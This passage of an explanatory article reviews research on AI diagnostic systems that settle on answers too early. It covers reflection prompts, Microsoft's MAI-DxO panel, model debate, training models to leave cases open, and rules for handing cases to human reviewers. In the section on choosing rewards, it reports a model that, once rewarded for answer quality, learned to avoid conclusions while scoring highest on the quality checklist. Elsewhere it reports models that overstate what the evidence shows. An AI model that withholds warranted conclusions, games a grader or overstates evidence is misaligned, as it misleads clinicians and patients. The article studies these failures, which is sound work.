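About half of the fall in the trap rate came from the training phase. The system practised on 853 cases, with up to 20 for each of the 49 diseases in the test. When it got a case wrong, it received feedback from GPT-5 and tried again, up to three times. The system then stored the successful reasoning and a summary of what it had learned about each disease. This training is closer to the Brazilian residents' practice with look-alike diseases than to reflection. The practice cases came from the same collection of computer-generated patients as the test, so the gain may be smaller with real patients.

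The training phase also improved accuracy on the changed cases less than the trap rate suggests. When Qwen3-32B alone got the original case right, it solved the changed case 29% of the time. This rate was 36% with structured reflection and 35% with the training cases. The training cases helped the system solve many more original cases, but when the decisive finding changed, their main effect was that the system gave a different wrong diagnosis instead of the old one. The comparison is imperfect because the changed versions of the additional original cases it solved may have been harder.

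Structured reflection therefore looks useful, but the system also searched PubMed, a database of medical research, while it reflected. Some of the benefit may have come from the information it found. All these results come from one fairly small model, and a stronger reasoning model might already do much of this reflection without help.

### A panel with an appointed challenger

Microsoft's MAI-DxO takes a different approach. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how a single language model plays five doctors:

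- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each new finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- **Dr. Stewardship** argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
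- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. It can give a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold, and it can't change that diagnosis later.

Microsoft's researchers tested the panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient, and the panel has to request everything else from a separate model that holds the full case file. If the panel orders a test the original doctors never did, that model invents a result that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the panel was on the wrong track.

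The latest results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases, according to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. On more typical cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. These were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital.

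The system's large lead over the physicians is little evidence that the panel helps, because the model does very well without it. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% working alone and 81.9% as a panel, while physicians without references scored 19.9%. The panel added about three points to a lead of nearly 60, and that gain wasn't statistically significant. The physicians were also generalists, who would normally refer such difficult cases to a specialist.

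The panel helped most other models more than it helped o3. Across models from several companies, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. With the panel, o3 ordered tests that would have cost an average of $4,735 per case, compared with $7,850 when it worked alone. On its own, o3 ordered more tests but chose them less well, so stopping too soon wasn't its main weakness here.

One patient in the study, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain scan and a recording of his brainwaves, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. This is anchoring without premature closure, like the doctor in the first section who keeps ordering tests for days. The panel asked the patient whether he had swallowed hand sanitiser, and he admitted it. The panel then confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

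### How much does the challenger contribute?

Nori and colleagues read cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. The panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression. They credit the difference partly to Dr. Challenger. But in the hand sanitiser case, it was Dr. Hypothesis who suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to something toxic in the hospital.

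A second example comes from a Chinese account of the *Science* paper, DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). A patient had months of falls, weak legs and bruising, along with bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5, working alone, concentrated on nerve disorders and never found the cause. The panel noticed that the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. A challenger could help here by objecting that a nerve disorder might explain the weak legs but not the bleeding gums. It is unclear from the account which of the five roles made the connection.

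These examples don't show how much of the improvement came from the challenger. The 2025 results compare the full panel with a model given only brief instructions, and they include no test of the other four roles without the challenger. Some of the improvement could come from keeping a ranked list of diagnoses or from more detailed instructions.

The test cases may also favour a challenger. The journal chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value, so the obvious diagnosis is probably wrong more often than in an ordinary clinic. None of the patients is healthy or has a harmless condition, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. In an ordinary clinic, the same challenger might lead the panel to abandon correct diagnoses. The emergency cases in the 2026 study partly address this concern, but they also test only the panel as a whole.

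A more informative experiment would run the panel with and without the challenger on the same mix of easy and hard cases, and count how often the challenger replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one and how often it did the reverse. Lambe and colleagues counted such changes among medical students who reflected, and found slightly more harmful changes than helpful ones.

### Can copies of one model correct each other?

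All five doctors in MAI-DxO are the same model, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues argue that debate cancels out errors only if they are independent. If a familiar pattern misleads every copy in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that three copies of a model choose between two diagnoses by majority vote. If each copy has a 20% chance of being wrong on an ordinary case, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of being wrong on a case with a tempting familiar answer, the majority is wrong about 78% of the time. Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, so it reduces errors on ordinary cases but increases them on cases prone to premature closure.

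Chen and colleagues tested two discussion systems, both using copies of Qwen3-32B, on the MedEinst pairs. In MDAgents, the copies take different roles and debate. DyLAN selects the copies that seem to contribute most. Chen and colleagues think this favours copies that already agree with the group.

| Set-up | Original case right | Both cases right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
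| MDAgents | 29.7% | 10.3% | 40.3% |
| DyLAN | 32.1% | 8.1% | 41.7% |

They conclude that discussion reinforced the familiar answer, but their figures don't support this well. Reinforcement should have raised the trap rate, but the rate fell slightly in both systems. Performance worsened most clearly on the original cases, where the familiar answer was correct but the groups gave it less often. Their other explanation, that the extra opinions added noise, fits these results better. Discussion still didn't help, since both systems solved fewer complete pairs than the model did alone.

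One possible reason a panel made up of copies of one model helped in Microsoft's study is that it could obtain new evidence. In MedEinst, the copies could only debate the text they already had. MAI-DxO's challenger can propose a test, and the result comes from outside the model. A habit shared by every copy may affect how they interpret bleeding gums, but it doesn't affect the patient's measured vitamin C level.

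Nori and colleagues ran several panels independently on each case and had another panel choose the best diagnosis. Accuracy with o3 rose from 81.9% to 85.5%, but the average cost of tests rose from $4,735 to $7,184. The final panel had more opinions to choose from, but the earlier panels had also gathered more evidence, which could also explain the improvement.

### Training a model when to stop

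Reflection and debate both leave the model's training unchanged. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (October 2026), Bi, Wang and Ma tried to change the habit of settling on an answer too early through further training. They used investigations of aircraft, rail, shipping and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server faults. These cases suit the problem because many official investigations end with "cause undetermined", so leaving a case open can be the correct answer.

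The model starts with a few pieces of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the remaining items, often more than a hundred. It requests items over up to 15 turns, keeping notes on its hypotheses. It then either closes the case and cites evidence for its conclusion, or leaves it open and states what is missing.

In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two attempts, then hit trees on the third. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. Official investigators concluded that the engine had lost power for unknown reasons. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, named the cylinder as the cause and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the exact mechanical cause could not be determined, but still closed the case.

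Gemini identified the right cause in 84% of the test cases, but in 91% it presented as established something the evidence only suggested. It also settled on a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined. Finding the likely answer is evidently a different skill from recognising whether the evidence proves it.

Bi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on 545 example investigations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote the examples from the official reports and their conclusions. Some examples ended with a cause, and others left the case open. The table shows the results, including those from a later round of training described below. Two AI judges assessed overstatement.

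| Model | Closed cases it should close | Left open cases it should leave open | Overstated, judged by GPT-6 Sol | Overstated, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 81.2% | 18.7% | 97% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 91% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 44.9% | 93.5% | 35% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned and rewarded | 81.2% | 85.4% | 38% | 20% |

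GPT-6 Sol had written the training examples, so as a judge it might favour a model that imitated them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave much lower rates of overstatement but also found a large improvement, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures. By GPT-6 Sol's judgement, fine-tuning barely raised the share of cases in which the model named the right cause, from 54% to 56%. The model mainly learned to hold back from conclusions, and it did so too often, leaving open more than half of the cases that it should have closed.

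When Bi and colleagues removed the open cases from the training examples, the model never left a case open. Instructions were a poor substitute for training. The safety prompt described earlier made models somewhat more cautious, but when Bi and colleagues only told the original Qwen model to keep organised notes on its hypotheses, it still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers.

### Does the model follow the evidence?

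A model could do well on this test by looking only at where each case came from, without weighing any evidence. Safety boards for transport and chemical accidents had usually established a cause, while the US aviation and vehicle-defect investigations in the collection usually hadn't. A rule that closes every case from the boards and leaves every other case open would correctly close 18 of the 23 cases with an established cause (78.3%) and correctly leave open 36 of the other 41 (87.8%). The average of the two is 83.0%, higher than Gemini's 79.3%.

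Bi and colleagues also tested whether a model leaves a case open when the evidence for closing it is removed. They took 23 cases with an established cause and removed the evidence that supported the conclusion. For comparison, they made another version of each case by removing the same number of unrelated items. A model that merely becomes cautious when it has less to read should react to both versions the same way.

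The fine-tuned model closed 52% of the cases when unrelated items were missing and 26% when the key evidence was missing. Gemini closed 100% and 93%, and the original Qwen model closed 93% and 87%. In a case about faulty air bags, the fine-tuned model closed the case when it had a document describing the manufacturer's campaign to repair the connectors. Without that document and the related crash tests, it treated the remaining warranty claims as only a possible sign of a defect and left the case open.

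This is the best evidence that the training taught more than general caution, though it comes from only 23 cases. GPT-6 Sol's citations determined which evidence counted as essential, so the evidence left in a reduced case may sometimes have been enough to justify closing it.

The example investigations included a ledger that marked each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened, much like a doctor's reflection table. When Bi and colleagues trained a model without the ledger, removing the key evidence lowered its closure rate by 9 percentage points more than removing unrelated items did. With the ledger, the difference was 26 points. Structured reflection may therefore work better as part of a model's training than as an instruction.

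### Choosing what to reward

To correct the excess caution, Bi and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each case several times, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt earned one point if the decision to close the case or leave it open matched the official outcome, and lost one point if it didn't. It also lost a small amount for faults such as citing evidence the model hadn't read.

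This brought the model back up to closing 81% of the closable cases, while it still left 85% of the undetermined cases open. The average of the two, 83.3%, is almost the same as the score of the rule that uses only a case's source. But when Bi and colleagues compared cases within each source, where that rule can score only 50%, the model's score rose from 60% to 74%.

The model closed the right cases more often, but its decisions depended less on the key evidence than before, and the share of its answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%. By the definition used for doctors, this combination is worrying.

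Bi and colleagues tried rewarding good reasoning as well as the right decision. They had another AI model mark each answer against a checklist and added those marks to the reward. After ten training steps, the model being trained had almost stopped closing cases. It closed only 17% of those it should have closed, down from 45%.

They suggest that the problem arose when every attempt at a case was wrong. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a case and wrongly leaves it open each time. If only the decision counts, all eight lose a point, and training doesn't favor any of them. If quality also counts, the best-written attempt scores higher than the other seven, so training makes the model more likely to produce it even though its decision was wrong. The fine-tuned model already left most closable cases open, so this probably happened often.

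The over-cautious model overstated its evidence in only 19% of its answers, the lowest rate of the three reward schemes, and scored highest on the quality checklist. Anyone who judged it on those measures alone would have chosen the version least willing to reach a conclusion. When Bi and colleagues rewarded quality only after a correct decision, they avoided most of the problem, but the model still did worse than with the simple reward.

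None of this training used medical cases, and the skill didn't clearly transfer to medicine. Of the 20 medical cases tested, 12 lacked a confirming finding and eight had one. The fine-tuned model left open 92% of the 12 but closed only 25% of the eight, while the original model left open 6% of the 12 and closed 88% of the eight. With so few cases, Bi and colleagues found no model clearly better than chance on them.

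A medical version would probably need its own training cases, including some that ended without a diagnosis. Published case reports are a poor source of unsolved cases, because doctors usually write them after finding the answer. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network might be a better source, since most of its early patients remained undiagnosed after a full evaluation.

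## When should an AI system hand a case to someone else?

When a model leaves a case open, someone else still has to find out what is wrong with the patient. Specialists have limited time, so a hospital may not be able to send them every open case, and some of the cases that most need a specialist are ones the model answers confidently. Most systems decide whether to hand over a case by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. This works when the scores are reliable, but they are often least reliable on unfamiliar cases. A system therefore also needs criteria that don't depend on its own confidence.

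### The cost rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for a system that can either answer or refuse. It should answer only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of an error, is less than the cost of a review. It should therefore hand over a case when the chance of an error is above

**deferral threshold = cost of a review / cost of an error**

The rule for handing over a case is the testing threshold from the first section, with a reviewer in place of a test. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the system should hand over the case when its chance of being wrong is at least 1/20, or 5%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule in terms of confidence, with the system refusing to answer unless the probability of its best answer is above 95%.

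Suppose (with invented numbers) that a system sees 1,000 patients who fall into three groups. Costs are in units of one review.

| Patients | Chance of error | Errors if the system answers | Cost of those errors | Cost of reviewing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2% | 14 | 280 | 700 |
| 200 | 8% | 16 | 320 | 200 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 600 | 100 |

Answering all 1,000 cases costs 1,200, and sending them all for review costs 1,000. Under Chow's rule, the system answers the 700 safest cases and hands over the other 300, which brings the total cost down to 580.

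The example also shows why handing over more cases brings less and less benefit, a pattern that Chow noted and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes. Preventing one error takes about three reviews among the riskiest 100 patients, about 12 in the middle group, and 50 in the safest group.

The 5% threshold holds only if the reviewer is always right. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases, the expected loss from each handover is 1 for the review plus 2 for the reviewer's own errors (10% of 20), and the threshold rises to 15%. The middle group should then stay with the system, which makes fewer errors on those patients than the reviewers do.

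A more serious problem is that the system has to estimate its own chance of error. It only needs to place each case on the correct side of the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is a little too strict in objecting that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If the threshold is between 3% and 30%, mistaking a 2% risk for 3% changes nothing, but mistaking 30% for 3% means that nobody reviews the patients who most need it.

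### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, even if the scores don't match actual accuracy. Handing off every case with an estimated error risk above 5% requires good calibration, while picking out the safest tenth of cases requires only good discrimination.

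Some models are reasonably calibrated on ordinary exam questions. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was right 82% to 84% of the time and stated slightly lower confidence than that, while older models such as GPT-4o were overconfident.

A model that does well on average can still do badly on one kind of case. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was mildly underconfident overall. In most conditions it was always right, with average confidence between 75% and 85%. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are too few to give a precise error rate. Still, confidence was only slightly lower than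 in the conditions where the model was always right, so a confidence threshold for handing off cases would have done little to separate these cases from the others.

Unreliable confidence seems to be a general problem in medical models. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that their calibration worsens when new cases differ from those used in development, and that self-reported confidence is a poor guide to correctness in radiology and other specialties.

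Rare diseases are an extreme case. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a sample of 2,000 published patient records, each reduced to a list of findings in standard terms. Of these patients, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, meaning one that affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 people. The stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a small open model, differed from its accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points for less rare diseases and 73 points for ultra-rare ones.

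On the ultra-rare cases, the same model gave its right answers higher confidence than most of its wrong ones. But so few of its answers were right that selecting the most confident ones still didn't produce a trustworthy group.

### A ceiling that confidence can't raise

Suppose a model ranks the right disease first for 4.6% of patients, or 46 out of 1,000, and the system answers only the 100 cases in which it is most confident and hands over the rest. Even if its confidence scores are perfect, those 100 cases can include at most 46 right answers, so at least 54 are wrong.

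Researchers call the share of cases that a system answers its coverage, and its accuracy on those cases its selective accuracy. If *p* is the accuracy on all cases and *c* is the coverage, then

**selective accuracy ≤ *p* / *c*** (and never more than 100%)

A system that is right on 4.6% of all cases and answers only 10% of them can be right on at most 46% of the cases it answers. The same calculation can show whether a target is possible. For example, to be right on half of the cases it answers while answering a tenth of them, a system must be right on at least 5% of all cases.

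All eight small open models that Jiang and colleagues tested failed this test on ultra-rare diseases, with accuracy between 0.7% and 4.6%. Seven of them had scored 33% to 41% on the less rare diseases, so a single accuracy figure for all patients would have hidden the failure. The table shows four of the 16 model set-ups.

| Model | Right disease ranked first (ultra-rare) | Ceiling when answering 10% |
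|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.6% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 46% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 7.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 22.4% | 100% |

Better calibration can't help a system that fails the test, because it only changes the stated confidence in answers that are already wrong. The developers need a more accurate model, a lower target, or a different product. If an answer counts as correct when the right disease appears anywhere in a list of five, the ceiling no longer rules out four of the eight small models.

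Passing the test doesn't guarantee success either. If Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2% or 3% of cases, its ceiling would be 100%, but only about 11% of the answers it was most confident in were right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better, with 76% to 79% of its most confident tenth of answers right if every tied score counts in its favour. The ceiling is therefore a problem for weak models on rare diseases, not for confidence scores in general.

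### Is the answer right, or is the right answer missing?

A system that ranks diseases can fail in two ways that call for different handovers. The right disease may be on the list but not at the top, in which case a specialist could compare the leading candidates. The disease may also be missing from the list, perhaps because nobody has described it yet. Developers often use the top score to check for both failures, but Jiang and colleagues show why that score alone may not be enough.

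They explain this by dividing each disease's score into a part specific to that disease and a part shared by every disease on the patient's list. For instance, a long record may raise all the scores together. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes the shared part. An invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of doing this.

| Patient | Top score | Second score | Gap |
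|---|---|---|---|
| A: long record, two diseases fit about equally | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| B: shorter record, one disease fits much better | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| C: nothing fits well | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Patient A looks safest when cases are ranked by top score, although the system can barely separate A's two leading diseases. Ranking by the gap between the top two scores correctly favours patient B, but it also makes patient C look nearly as safe as B. C's leading disease has a low score, which is a reason for caution, but the gap shows only how far it is ahead of the next disease.

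Jiang and colleagues couldn't test this second danger with the rare-disease records, because the right disease was always among the candidates. Instead, they used a program that searches scientific abstracts for evidence about a claim, and deleted some of the relevant abstracts. The gap was better than the top score at showing whether the first result was relevant (0.84 against 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it was the worst of three signals at showing whether any relevant abstract remained. This isn't medical evidence, but the gap is calculated by the same subtraction whatever the program ranks.

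The top score isn't always a good way to check whether the right answer is missing from the system's options. A patient's top score could be low because none of the options fit or because the record is short. When scores aren't comparable between cases, the system needs information beyond the scores, such as how much evidence each record contains.

### What happened with Exomiser

Exomiser, the diagnostic software described earlier, gave the clearest medical result. Jiang and colleagues ran it without genetic data on the 939 ultra-rare cases, and it ranked the right gene first in 13.3%. In the 10% of cases with the largest gap between the top two scores, it was right 29.0% of the time, with a plausible range of 18% to 43%.

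The top score was useless for this purpose. So many patients tied near the top that no cut-off could select just a tenth of them, and Exomiser's answer was right for between 0% and 4.3% of the selected group, depending on how the researchers broke the ties. Exomiser also reports a measure of statistical significance, which a hospital might reasonably try first. Among the tenth of cases that looked best by that measure, its answer was right only 7.5% of the time, less than the average for all patients.

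Doubling the accuracy helps decide whose list a specialist should read first, but it doesn't justify accepting the answer, since about seven in ten of the selected patients still had the wrong gene at the top. Hospitals usually give Exomiser genetic data too, which could break many of the ties, so the result applies only when those data are missing. Accuracy here also means naming the right gene, which is not quite the same as naming the right disease.

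The researchers' own ranking program, which compares a patient's findings with published disease profiles, appeared to do much better. It was right in about 80% of the tenth of cases it selected. But some profiles came from the same publications as the patients. To limit this overlap, the main analysis removed findings supported only by the patient's own publication. A stricter version of that control cut the figure to 12.3%. The true value is probably between the two. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases.

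The gap also depended on how many findings were in the patient's record. The program selected none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, compared with a quarter of those with more than 15. Yet it ranked the right disease first for 19.4% of the patients with sparse records, not much below the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven findings. A hospital using this rule would hand over every patient with a sparse record, and these are often patients at a first visit.

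Developers also cannot tell from the scores alone whether to use the gap or the top score. Jiang and colleagues proved that two sets of patients can produce identical scores even though the gap works better than the top score in one set and worse in the other. Someone has to check both signals against cases with known diagnoses, which are scarce for the rarest diseases.

### Reasons that don't depend on stated confidence

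A system can also answer the same question several times and hand over the case if the answers differ. Shidara and colleagues found that agreement across 15 runs still helped show which answers were right on the trick questions in mARC. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) applies the idea to prescribing, with cases going to a specialist when different versions of the prompt lead to different drug recommendations.

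But repeated answers can agree because they share a mistake. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer US licensing exam questions eight times each. All eight answers matched on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) they were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues tried to catch these errors by having the system search for evidence against its own answer and then answer again, much like the appointed challenger in the previous section. The system changed its answer 14% to 27% of the time when it had been wrong and 3% to 6% of the time when it had been right. A change is therefore a warning sign, but the system kept most of its wrong answers.

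Combining this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another let the system answer 55% of the unanimous questions with a 9% error rate. For every 100 such questions, it would hand over 45, catching about eight of the 13 errors but also sending about 37 correct answers for review. The error rate among the answers it kept would still exceed the 5% threshold. Whether catching those eight errors justifies the 45 reviews depends on how much a review costs.

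Disagreement is more informative when it comes from an independent reader. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a setup in which an AI system and a person each read photographs of the back of the eye, and an arbitrator decides when they disagree. This setup needed much less human reading than having two people read every image, with comparable accuracy in some settings, but a person still has to read each image once.

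Another approach is to use a detector that directly measures how much a new case differs from those used to build or test the system, and hands the case over if the difference is too large. Wang and colleagues cite a medical assistant with a separate scorer for questions outside its scope, but the scorer's threshold has no guaranteed error rate.

Such a detector is useful because guarantees about error rates tend to assume that new patients resemble old ones, and hospitals will keep seeing diseases that were absent from the earlier data. Jiang and colleagues tested a rule designed to keep errors below a stated limit. When the test included only diseases absent from the data used to set the rule, errors exceeded the limit in 11% to 44% of trials.

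The detector can miss a rare disease that looks ordinary, which limits its use against premature closure. The girl with hereditary angioedema first came to her doctor with stomach pain, and nothing about that visit would have been far from the training data. Her case should have been reopened later, when her hands swelled and allergy tablets didn't help.

Those events suggest two further triggers. One is that the system could hand over a case when the leading diagnosis doesn't explain an important finding. For example, a nerve disorder would not have explained the bleeding gums of the patient with scurvy. This works only if the model identifies the finding as unexplained, and models in the MedEinst tests often interpreted the decisive finding to fit the wrong diagnosis. Long hospital records also contain so many findings that the leading diagnosis will nearly always leave some unexplained,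 so somebody has to decide which ones matter.

A failed treatment is harder to explain away, provided the system recorded in advance what should improve and by when. The system could then refer the patient automatically if that date passes without improvement. The drawbacks are that the patient has already lost that time, that treatment can fail even when the diagnosis is correct, and that users may never tell a chat assistant how the treatment went.

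Fixed danger signs trigger a handoff immediately. Like an early warning score in a hospital, a rule outside the model can send everyone with back pain and trouble passing urine to a doctor, however likely the model rates a disc problem. Neither a confident patient nor a plausible explanation can override the rule, but it covers only dangers that somebody thought to list.

Using several of these triggers should catch more errors, because they miss different cases, but it will also raise more false alarms. If five triggers each independently flag 10% of the cases that the system got right, together they will send 41% of its correct answers for review.

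### Learning who is better at what

All these triggers depend only on whether the system might be wrong. Learned deferral also depends on whether the reviewer would do better. A program uses past cases to estimate how often the model and the reviewer are right on each kind of case, then sends a new case to whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right on each of two cases. A fixed confidence threshold would treat them alike, but learned deferral would hand over the one that reviewers get right 85% of the time and keep the one that they get right 60% of the time.

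CoDoC, a Google system from 2023, is an early medical example of a system that learns when to hand a case to someone else. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it learns from past cases, using the AI model's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient had the disease, as established for example by biopsy. A few hundred cases are typically enough. CoDoC tends to accept the AI's answer when the model's confidence score is very low or very high, and to send cases in the middle to a clinician.

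On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than common clinical practice without missing more cancers. In simulations, it also cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. Both results come from historical data, so no clinician worked with the system. CoDoC also doesn't use the image itself, so it treats an unfamiliar case with a very high or very low score like any other case with that score.

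Later systems have used differences in skill more directly. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis on liver scans, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the work between them reduced the number of scans radiologists had to read by 74% to 92%.

Training an AI system to decide when to defer to a human doesn't always improve accuracy. Researchers usually simulate the human reviewers, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists 91.9%. A standard system that learned to choose between them was no more accurate than the AI alone, at 92.0%.

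Sun and colleagues then added a third choice, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion. This small change raised accuracy substantially, to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to a radiologist. But the system did equally well when its only input was the condition in question. It had apparently learned that some readers are better at some conditions, which is useful, but not how to identify patients who are hard to diagnose. The researchers also merged all the radiologists into one average reader, so the result may not hold for any particular doctor.

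A reviewer's skill can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the reviewer's recent accuracy and sends the reviewer fewer cases when it drops. It beat standard learned deferral on three tasks, including chest X-rays, though the reviewers in those tests were simulated. The system needs to know whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right, and in a clinic that may take weeks to find out.

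A system that learns when to defer needs labelled cases, whether it hands over to a person or to another model. *L2D-Clinical* (2026), which passes some clinical texts to GPT-5, lists this requirement as a limitation. For a disease with a handful of known patients, there may be no record of how often the model or the specialist is right.

### When too many cases go to the reviewer

Chow's rule gives every review the same penalty, but the penalty should be larger when other cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for waiting to the rule, including the delay that each handover causes for later cases. The threshold then changes with queue length. Suppose an error still carries 20 times the penalty of a review without delay. If delay raises the total penalty for a handover from 1 to 4, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%.

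In the earlier example, the 200 patients with an 8% risk would get a reviewer on a quiet morning but not on a busy afternoon. This limits total harm, but two identical patients would receive different care. The calculation also counts the same harm per hour of waiting for every case, whereas a hospital would have to move a suspected aortic dissection ahead of a rash.

Saketos and colleagues identify another problem. Nobody checks the model's answer when the system accepts it, so the system learns only from the cases it hands over. If a few early reviews make one type of case look safe, the system may stop sending that type for review, and the mistake may never be found. This resembles premature closure, but in the rule for handing over cases. Their solution is to assume the worst plausible accuracy for each type of case until enough reviews show otherwise. The system therefore hands over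 more cases at first, which takes more of the reviewers' time but shows how accurate the model is on each type.

Some handovers are unnecessary because the case only needs one more fact. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models a choice between making a diagnosis, requesting one more piece of evidence, and passing the case to a clinician. They used 50 simulated patients, each at four stages of evidence. On 137 of the 200 resulting cases, the models didn't all choose the same action.

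Qwen 3.8 27B requested more evidence in half of the cases that were already complete. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of those cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra handed cases over more often than Gemini. A hospital that switches models could therefore change how many patients its specialists see, even if its rules stay the same. With more options than answering or abstaining, Qwen made fewer wrong diagnoses but also fewer right ones.

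Counting handovers can't show whether a system is too cautious. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) recommends checking whether errors are more common among the cases a system hands over, and whether the reviewer then improves on the system's answers. The second check matters because a handover can change what the reviewer does.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this kind of handoff with 259 clinicians and written cases of patients who couldn't get enough oxygen. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, which could occur together. An AI system gave a separate prediction for each condition. For one group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones,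 and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

| On the conditions where the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 62% | 31% |
| Clinicians shown the AI's prediction | 50% | 41% |
| Clinicians told that the AI defers | 55% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. They always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have played a part. However, tiredness seems unlikely to increase missed treatments while leaving unnecessary ones almost unchanged, at 40% without AI and 41% when the AI deferred.

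Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean the condition was absent, or focused more on the conditions that the AI did score. Before seeing the AI's predictions, everyone in the deferral group had to confirm that a withheld prediction meant neither yes nor no. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to establish that experience made the difference.

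## Do human reviewers catch an AI's premature diagnosis?

Hospitals rely on human reviewers to catch an AI system's mistakes, but a reviewer often sees the AI's answer before she has finished her own assessment. That answer can then anchor her judgment, as a nurse's mention of heart failure did for emergency doctors. Suppose a system suggests pneumonia for a breathless patient. The reviewer looks for a fever and a cough, finds both, and approves the diagnosis without considering other causes or asking about the patient's recent operation.

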